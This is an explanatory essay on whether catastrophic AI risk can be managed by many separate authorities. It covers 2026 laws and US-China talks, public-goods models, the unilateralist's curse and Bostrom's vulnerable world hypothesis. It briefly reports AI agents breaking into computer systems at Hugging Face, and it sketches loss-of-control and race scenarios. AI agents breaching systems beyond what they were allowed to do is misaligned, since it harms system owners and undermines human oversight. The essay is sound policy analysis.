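# The weakest-link objection to decentralized management of catastrophic AI risk

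## What decentralized management of AI risk means, and what it covers today

The weakest-link objection is an argument against leaving catastrophic AI risk to many separate authorities. If one reckless developer or one lax jurisdiction can cause a global catastrophe, the argument goes, then safety requires rules that apply to everyone, which a mix of national laws, company policies and partial agreements cannot provide.

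Suppose ten jurisdictions have companies that can build a dangerous AI system. Nine of them require outside testing before release, inspect laboratories and shut down developers who refuse. The tenth does none of this. A company there trains a system that helps a small group make and spread a lethal pathogen, and people die in all ten jurisdictions. The nine governments enforced their rules consistently, but the rules did not protect their citizens from this company. They may even have made matters worse by giving developers who found them too strict a reason to move to the tenth jurisdiction.

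A catastrophe, in this argument, is irreversible harm on a civilizational scale, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Ordinary regulation relies heavily on compensation, punishment and correction after an accident, which are of little use against such harm. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. A holdout is a state or developer that stays outside a safety regime or leaves it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it. Such models complicate the example because a user in the tenth jurisdiction can download a model that a company published elsewhere, even if the jurisdiction has no laboratory of its own.

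### Centralization and universality

Decentralized management means handling AI risk through many separate authorities (states, firms, standards bodies, small coalitions) with no single body in charge. Universal coverage means binding and enforced safety rules that reach every actor able to cause a catastrophe, whether or not that actor consents. Decentralization concerns who makes and enforces the rules, which is a separate question from whom the rules reach, so decentralized management is not the opposite of universal coverage.

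In the example of the ten jurisdictions, centralization and full coverage can each occur without the other. If the nine strict governments hand their powers to one international inspectorate with a single rulebook and staff, management among them is centralized, but the tenth jurisdiction is still outside it. If the tenth instead passes an equally strict law and enforces it through its own agency, every dangerous developer faces binding rules, even though ten agencies apply ten statutes and nobody is in charge of the whole. The weakness of this second arrangement is that any of the ten legislatures can repeal its law. A central body has a similar weakness if its members are free to withdraw.

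Universal coverage also needs to include only actors able to cause a catastrophe, so a country with no developer near the frontier could have no AI law without leaving any of them uncovered. That holds only while dangerous capability stays with a few developers. Once a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, anyone with the hardware to run it needs to be covered too. Carefully stated, the objection is therefore that some of the relevant actors are not covered. Someone could accept that and still prefer many authorities to a central institution.

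### What the law requires in December 2026

Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models, but the risks are global. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact and examines the rules of places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union.

The EU has the most demanding law in that group. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which it defines as general and competent at a wide range of distinct tasks, and places separate obligations on models that carry systemic risk. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, request its withdrawal from the European market and fine providers that do not comply. The Act applies to any company that offers its model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies,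 but a company can largely escape it by keeping its model out of Europe.

Scholars disagree about how far the Act shapes models sold elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's contrast with European data-protection law, which made firms rebuild their data systems and so left them no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. With AI, the trained model is the expensive part, and it can stay the same everywhere while only the paperwork changes. On this view, a provider can cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda had argued the opposite about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Its safety measures apply to the model itself, and customizing a model for each market is costly, so the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. If Iradukunda is right, one regional authority protects people far beyond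 its borders, but only through companies that want European customers. A developer willing to do without those customers has no such incentive. Anton Leicht, the sceptic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, doubts the Act's force even within the EU, citing repeated delays and the political fragility of enforcing it against frontier developers.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Illinois and New York have also passed laws, although New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. The accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, as are companies' own safety policies, which the companies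 can rewrite.

China regulates AI mainly at the level of services and their outputs. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) write that China is exploring content labelling and safety assessment through two legal instruments, the interim measures on generative AI services and the measures on labelling synthetic content. The Chinese government has also issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its second version, and other policy documents that address the risk of losing control of the technology. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept much of the weakest-link objection. They argue that regulation by individual countries or regions struggles to constrain a technology whose effects cross borders, and they want a global framework centred on the United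 Nations.

Elsewhere, very little is legally binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed primary legal texts from twenty jurisdictions, as of 30 July 2026, and coded each provision in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, but only five have more than one in each. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated.

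The paper is a working draft, and its count of provisions gives trivial and severe duties equal weight, so the 22 percent is a rough guide to how much protection exists. The finding about evaluation does not depend on that count. Nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions either leave developers' testing to guidance and goodwill or do not address it. Many have set up bodies to study advanced models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close many domestic gaps without a treaty, before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

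### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have no common rules on AI, but they have started a dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also founded a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI).

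The United States and China have not agreed on what should trigger use of the channel. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compared it with the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as agents built on OpenAI models had done at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious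 incidents, or it will not have the information to share.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described part of the US-China agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

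Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations and that a human must always take part in the decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), described the outcome as "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase should carry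 little weight without a published text. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI on the same day.

So November added a plan to compare testing methods and, according to one side, a principle about the use of force. Bessent did not describe any way for either government to check the other's conduct. The principle also applies only to armed forces, not to private companies such as OpenAI, which was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Unlike wider declarations, though, the dialogue includes both countries at the frontier.

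### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Other governments have asked for much more. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders initially signed it, from twenty countries and the EU, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They urged companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and urged governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross defined levels of capability. Støre likened this institution to the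 International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), or South Korea, according to The Tribune. The statement is not binding. It creates no agency or testing regime and leaves the capability levels for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). If the signatories alone founded the institution they describe, this central body would lack universal coverage, and the countries outside it would include the two where developers build most of the leading models.

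France issued its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Including frontier developers is an advance on the September statement and shows that a company can join an arrangement its government declines. However, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety organization CeSIA complained that the text is weak.

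### Where the gaps are

In the example of the ten jurisdictions, the holdout was equal to the others. In reality, the governments most willing to accept binding international rules have the least to regulate. The United States and China could each bind their own developers by domestic law without joining an international agreement, and that would bring coverage much closer to universal. At present, an American developer answers to a few US states and, if it sells there, to Europe. A Chinese developer that avoids the European market answers mainly to Beijing. Neither is subject to a common standard for when a system is too dangerous to build.

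Open-weight models leave a second gap. An evaluation rule can stop a company from publishing a dangerous model if the company is subject to it. Once the model is published, no one can recall it, and the laws of the publisher's country do not bind users abroad.

Timing may be the most serious difficulty. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement can begin only after harm occurs. Incident reporting has a similar flaw. Gomez and colleagues compared California's rules with the EU's and identified three omissions, which Schwab and colleagues also found in their sample: no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible.

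## The argument that one failure is enough, and its mathematics

The argument behind the example of the ten jurisdictions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One actor, acting alone, can cause a global catastrophe.
2. Several actors will have this ability.
3. At least one of them, if left alone, will be reckless, mistaken or malicious.
4. A patchwork of national laws, company policies and partial agreements leaves some of them uncovered.
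5. Therefore, only universal coverage is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because premises 3 and 4 could be true of different actors. The rules could cover the reckless developer and miss only a careful one. Defenders of the objection can answer that reckless developers tend to be the uncovered ones, because those who most dislike safety rules have the strongest reason to avoid them. Whether one reckless holdout is "enough" also depends on how much risk the uncovered actors add, unless one accepts no risk.

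Each of the four main replies denies a different premise. People who rely on defences deny premise 1 (which the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes to all technology in his "vulnerable world" hypothesis) because they think society can block or contain most attempts, so one actor's failure need not become everyone's catastrophe. Others deny premise 2 because they expect only a few developers to reach the danger threshold, the level of capability at which a system could cause or enable a catastrophe. Advocates of deterrence deny premise 3 because a developer that would otherwise be reckless may behave well if it fears punishment. Deterrence works less well against honest mistakes, since a developer that believes its system is safe does not expect to be punished. Advocates of controlling chips and other shared inputs deny premise 4. If a government refuses to sign a treaty, the countries that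 supply its developers with chips can still constrain it without its consent. The risk is lower even if one of these replies is only partly right.

### Minimum, maximum and sum

The term "weakest link" comes from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that are available to everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If xᵢ is the contribution of actor i and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, his three rules are:

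- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences to illustrate three kinds of public good. If the strength of a wall depends on the combined work of its builders, defence is a total-effort good. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, defence is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, defence is a best-shot good.

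Hirshleifer concluded that when contributions are voluntary, the shortfall in a public good is milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and more severe under the best-shot rule. An actor that contributes less than everyone else to a weakest-link good lowers the level it enjoys itself, so it cannot free-ride. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. So calling safety a weakest-link good is not, on its own, an argument for compulsion.

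Varian's model shows what else the argument needs. Agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and values a working system at vᵢ. The system works with probability P(X), which rises with X but at a diminishing rate. The agent's expected payoff is

vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ.

An agent that determined X by itself would add effort until the benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, which happens when vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ. This preferred level of effort is higher when the benefit-cost ratio vᵢ/cᵢ is higher. Under total effort, the agent with the highest ratio supplies its preferred amount and the others contribute nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above the lowest contribution is wasted, so each agent voluntarily matches the lowest contribution among the others, but only up to its own preferred level. The agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio therefore sets the reliability of the whole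 system.

Suppose that all n agents are identical, with v = 1 and the same cost c. The best common effort x for the group maximizes nP(x) − ncx, which requires P′(x) = c. Each agent's preferred level satisfies the same condition. Voluntary effort can therefore be optimal for any number of agents, in which case a central authority could not improve on it.

The problem arises when agents differ. If they value the system equally but have different costs, the planner wants P′(x) to equal the average cost, but voluntary effort stops where P′(x) equals the highest cost. Varian notes that the highest cost is likely to rise as agents are added, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows.

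For example, let P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so that an agent with v = 1 prefers a reliability of 1 − c. Nine developers have a cost of 0.05 and would choose 95 percent reliability. A tenth has a cost of 0.5 and would choose 50 percent, so all ten get 50 percent. The best level for the group is 90.5 percent. The nine would gain much more from moving to that level than the tenth would lose, but the tenth won't move unless the others pay or force it to. Payment would work on a developer that finds safety expensive, but not on one that wants to do harm.

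Varian's own remedy is a negligence rule, which can produce the right effort from everyone in the weakest-link case. He shows that strict liability, under which an agent pays whenever the system fails, does not generally do so. Under the negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and an agent that falls below it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. If the standard is the best level for the group and everyone else meets it, an agent below the standard always gains by raising its effort. But the rule works only on agents that the court can reach, and only if the court and the defendant's money survive the failure. They might not survive a catastrophe, so governments would have to enforce the standard beforehand.

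*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for requiring frontier developers to carry insurance, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry while leaving its competitors with most of the costs. The paper predicts that developers will take much less care than is efficient, and suggests that a mandate could force them into a common system of self-regulation. This would deal with careless developers in a country that adopts the mandate, but developers elsewhere would not have to buy the insurance.

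### What happened in experiments

Even identical agents may fail to reach the good outcome that Varian's model allows. If everyone else does nothing, one agent's effort achieves nothing, so everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Every common level of effort between zero and the lowest of the agents' preferred levels is an equilibrium too. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these because everyone prefers it. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, derive the same range of equilibria but note that experiments have not supported his expectation.

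In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested all three rules on human subjects. When the subjects contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When they made sealed contributions simultaneously, they progressed only partway towards the ideal. Varian's model explains why taking turns helps. An agent that moves first knows that the next agent will match its effort, up to the next agent's own preferred level, so it need not hold back for fear of wasting effort.

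The number of players also matters. Gillet and Van Vugt summarize earlier experiments in which groups of two contributed efficiently, groups of three did fairly well, and larger groups had difficulty. Laboratory games are very different from relations between governments, and their players don't command armies or answer to shareholders. Still, the results give some reason to think that two frontier powers that can observe each other's precautions are in a better position than a dozen that can't.

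### Which kind of good AI safety is

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies a similar classification to global public goods. According to Anomaly's review of the book (2009), his examples include a system for deflecting an asteroid, which one country could build for everyone, and the eradication of polio, which requires every country to take part. Problems such as ozone depletion and climate change fall between these two, because they need the combined efforts of most countries but not of one as small as Monaco. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do.

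The incentives in mutual restraint differ from those in a pure weakest-link problem, even though one violation may spoil the result in both. In a pure weakest-link problem, an actor wants to do its part if it expects everyone else to do theirs, so it mainly needs reassurance. With mutual restraint, an actor may gain most by breaking the rule while everyone else obeys. This is closer to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player's pursuit of self-interest leaves the group worse off. Barrett (1999) uses the prisoners' dilemma as the standard model for many international problems.

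AI safety includes several of these goods. Research is close to best-shot, because a method that one laboratory discovers can protect everyone if others learn of it and use it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that such knowledge tends to spread through the field, although some of it also makes systems more capable, which gives rival states a reason to keep it secret. Watching for dangerous uses is more like total effort, because many contributions add up.

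Refraining from building or releasing a dangerous system matters most for the weakest-link objection. The physical outcome depends heavily on the worst actor, as in a weakest-link problem, but the incentives are those of a mutual-restraint problem. A developer that goes ahead may win a market or a military advantage, and the prize is greatest if it goes ahead alone. In Varian's model, an agent that takes less care only saves itself effort, and the saving does not depend on what the others do. If a prize for going ahead alone is added to the model, identical developers can all end up reckless, even though each would prefer a world in which all were careful. Competition is therefore a source of trouble in addition to the differences between actors.

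Writers on AI policy often conflate the free-rider problem with the weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies and states may invest too little in safety because they expect to benefit from others' investment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this warning and adds that one company's strong safeguards give limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems. Both points are reasonable, but they cannot be about the same good, because a company cannot rely on others' precautions if safety is a weakest-link good.

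The distinction affects the remedy. Free riding on research is a funding problem, which a rich country can solve alone. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and self-interest to supply a public good whether or not others help. The United States and China could each fund a great deal of safety research alone, but neither can exercise restraint on the other's behalf.

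### Why independent risks are not a strict minimum

If fifty laboratories each have a small chance of causing a disaster, the fiftieth adds to the danger even if it is as careful as the rest. Catastrophic risk therefore does not follow a strict minimum, in which overall safety equals that of the least safe actor. Under a strict minimum, improving any other actor would achieve nothing, and adding one would do no harm unless it was worse than the worst already there.

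Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes a rule that covers such intermediate cases. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and takes their weighted sum. A weight of one on the smallest and zero on the others gives the weakest link, equal weights of one give the ordinary sum, and weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest give something in between.

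For catastrophes, probability theory gives the combination directly. Suppose that each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their risks are independent. One actor avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 percent, five actors produce an annual risk of 4.9 percent, and fifty produce 39.5 percent. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so five actors over ten years also produce a cumulative risk of 39.5 percent. The 1 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real values of p.

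When actors differ in risk, the chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. If nine actors each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a tenth has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.70), or about 36 percent. Making the nine perfectly safe would lower this only to 30 percent, while reducing the tenth actor's risk to 1 percent would lower it to 9.6 percent.

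We can now test the objection's claim about patchworks by comparing two worlds in which safety rules cut the risk from every actor they cover by 90%.

| Annual risk of catastrophe | No rules | Rules that miss some actors | Rules that reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty actors at 1% each | 39.5% | 13.1% (forty covered) | 4.9% |
| Nine actors at 1%, one at 30% | 36.1% | 30.6% (the nine covered) | 3.9% |

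If the risk is spread evenly among actors, a patchwork of rules that covers four-fifths of them removes about two-thirds of the danger. If most of the risk comes from one actor outside the rules, covering nine-tenths of the actors removes only about 15 percent. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to an agreement's value. The objection is strong if the holdouts are much more dangerous than the members, and fairly weak if the two groups are similar.

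The right-hand column also poses a problem for supporters of universal coverage. An annual risk of 4.9 percent compounds to about 39 percent over a decade. Rules that cover everyone but remove only nine-tenths of the danger delay the catastrophe without making it unlikely, so making the rules more effective may be as urgent as extending them.

All these figures assume that the actors' risks are independent, which is doubtful. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the safety of different actors' systems can be correlated even if the actors never coordinate, for example because making AI systems safe turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the problem is hard, in which case each of fifty actors has a 10 percent risk, and that otherwise there is no risk at all. Each actor's overall risk is still 1 percent, but the total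 risk is now about 10 percent instead of 39.5 percent. The lower total is only partly reassuring, because if the problem is hard, a catastrophe somewhere is almost certain.

The formula also treats each actor's risk as fixed, whereas competition can change it. According to the same report, careful developers may cut back on safety to keep up with careless ones. If they refuse, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems. But the report also notes that social responsibility can go together with money and talent, which would leave reckless developers further behind. Which effect is larger determines whether the actor at 30 percent is at the frontier or years behind it.

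### The unilateralist's curse

The argument applies even when every actor means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that actors like these can do harm as a group merely because each is free to act alone.

In their model, N agents consider an initiative that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to go ahead only if the initiative is good for the world. No agent knows the initiative's true value, V\*. Each has an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error of its own, and acts if that estimate is above zero.

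Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and agents' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent wrongly judges the initiative beneficial if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that four agents all judge correctly is 0.841⁴, or 0.50, so at least one of them goes ahead about half the time. With ten agents, the figure is 82 percent. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the probability of an honest mistake. The outcome depends on the most optimistic agent's estimate, even though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate.

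Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin acted.

The curse also applies to governments. If every scientist defers to national law, legislatures make the decision, and the country with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to permit it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. In the weakest-link objection, the fifth nation would be called a holdout, though it may have good motives.

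The same mathematics applies to treaties that need every party's consent, because the most pessimistic party decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that all signatories must ratify, and vetoes in the UN Security Council, as examples. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and four governments judge it with the same errors as before, at least one wrongly refuses about half the time. A single mistake can therefore block a universal agreement that requires unanimous consent. Universal coverage avoids this problem only if it can bind actors that do not consent, which is why the definition includes them.

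### Can rational agents correct for it?

Agents that understand the curse can allow for it. Suppose four developers each have a similar model and are deciding whether to release it, and one has evidence that suggests release would be beneficial. Its choice makes a difference only if none of the other three releases, and in that case they have probably all seen evidence against release. Unless it has reason to trust its own judgment much more than theirs, it should become less confident that release would be beneficial. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly bid less than their own estimate of an object's value, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated it.

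Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when the values of possible initiatives and the errors in agents' estimates both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. At a threshold of 1, an initiative with a true value of −1 goes ahead only if someone's error is greater than 2. The chance of this among four agents is about 9 percent, compared with about half at a threshold of zero. The higher threshold also stops some good initiatives. When the true value is +1, all four agents hold back about 6 percent of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of zero.

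Individual caution works less well than deciding together. If everyone became so cautious that nobody ever acted, the others' inaction would no longer be evidence of anything, and an agent with a favourable estimate would have a reason to act again. In some cases, therefore, it is rational to act only some of the time. Suppose that fifteen agents each have evidence that is right 75 percent of the time, that good and bad initiatives are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally costly. If all the agents follow their own evidence, a bad initiative goes ahead 99 percent of the time. If they all follow the same rational equilibrium strategy, an agent with favourable evidence acts only about 15 percent of the time, but a bad initiative still goes ahead 43 percent of the time. A majority vote would approve a bad initiative less than 2 percent of the time.

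Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the Bayesian calculation in practice, and recommend simpler norms, such as obeying existing institutions or holding a vote. Such norms can sometimes work without a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. This is an encouraging case for decentralized management, but it required everyone who could have broken the moratorium to respect it. The Bayesian correction also assumes an agent that cares about the common good. A company that expects to profit from a release has a motive to trust its own estimate, and a malicious actor does not base its decision on an estimate of the common good.

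### Is unilateral action usually good?

A different reply accepts the mathematics and questions whether the curse does much harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who championed hand-washing. The essay argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and conformity already discourage independent action, so a further norm against it would mostly hold back progress. It adds that people already understand the risks in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem there.

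Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed their principle of conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They suggest that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority in the past. They also suggest that humanity may have been lucky, since centuries of scientific risk-taking could amount to a single large bet on innovation that happened to turn out well.

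The historical examples are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because none of the people in them risked an outcome from which the world could not recover. Tubman and Schindler rescued people, and Semmelweis proposed a practice that hospitals could have abandoned if he had been wrong. The essay's list also includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. He acted alone, but to help prevent an irreversible step. A record of successes can justify accepting many small failures, but not a failure that rules out further attempts. Some readers of the essay raised a similar objection, that newer technologies are more likely to have global and irreversible effects.

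Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful test than the historical average. He argues that institutions often manage the curse unintentionally. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other chemists might not, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where there are no such stages, and Armstrong lists rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He wrote that future AI belongs to all three categories. Ten years later, his point about regulation still largely holds, since most middle powers do not legally require evaluations that could catch a developer's honest mistake.

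## The case that only universal coverage will do

Some supporters of universal coverage expect technology to reach a point where nobody can catch a mistake at a later stage, so they think rules with gaps would only postpone a catastrophe. Bostrom makes this argument, with many reservations, about dangerous technology in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make it with very few reservations about superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

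### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and his main example is that the atomic bomb turned out to be hard to make. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, no government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

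His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national security interests.
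- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilization might recover from that, so his threshold is lower than irreversible harm. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

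Bostrom describes four ways the world could be vulnerable, and each has a counterpart in AI. In the case he calls "easy nukes", destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will carry it out. How easy it must be depends on how much damage one success does. Civilization would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. An AI model that put such a pathogen within reach of many small groups would create this vulnerability.

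In "safe first strike", only a few powerful actors can cause the devastation, but they have strong incentives to do things that cause it. Bostrom's AI example is a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks, so the race can end in disaster even though no developer wants one.

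In the "worse global warming" scenario, a great many actors each do a little damage. The AI Safety Fundamentals course describes something similar for AI, in which many businesses deploy moderately capable systems with harmful goals and together cause humanity to lose control permanently. This is not a weakest-link problem. Bostrom notes that the world can tolerate a few violators when harm accumulates slowly and visibly.

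In his remaining case, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk, and even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they believe it is safe. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet. The AI counterpart is a system that passes every test and then proves uncontrollable. Universal coverage would help only if it also improved the tests, since a world authority could make the same mistake as a company.

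### Why stopping half of the dangerous actors may achieve little

The weakest-link objection is strongest in the "easy nukes" case. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, so devastating civilization could take one person, ten or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely.

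For example, Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing 8,000 to 4,000 prevents devastation only if causing it takes between 4,000 and 8,000 people. That range is one of about thirteen doublings between 1 and 8,000, so if each is equally likely to contain the number required, the reduction helps in about 8 percent of cases.

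A patchwork that stops half of would-be attackers has the same weakness. Partial coverage did much better in the earlier example of fifty actors, because most of them would not have caused a catastrophe in a given year anyway. But it fails when thousands of people have the means and are determined to use them. Which example resembles AI more closely depends on how many people can obtain a dangerous system and what else they need to do harm with it.

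### The two governance gaps

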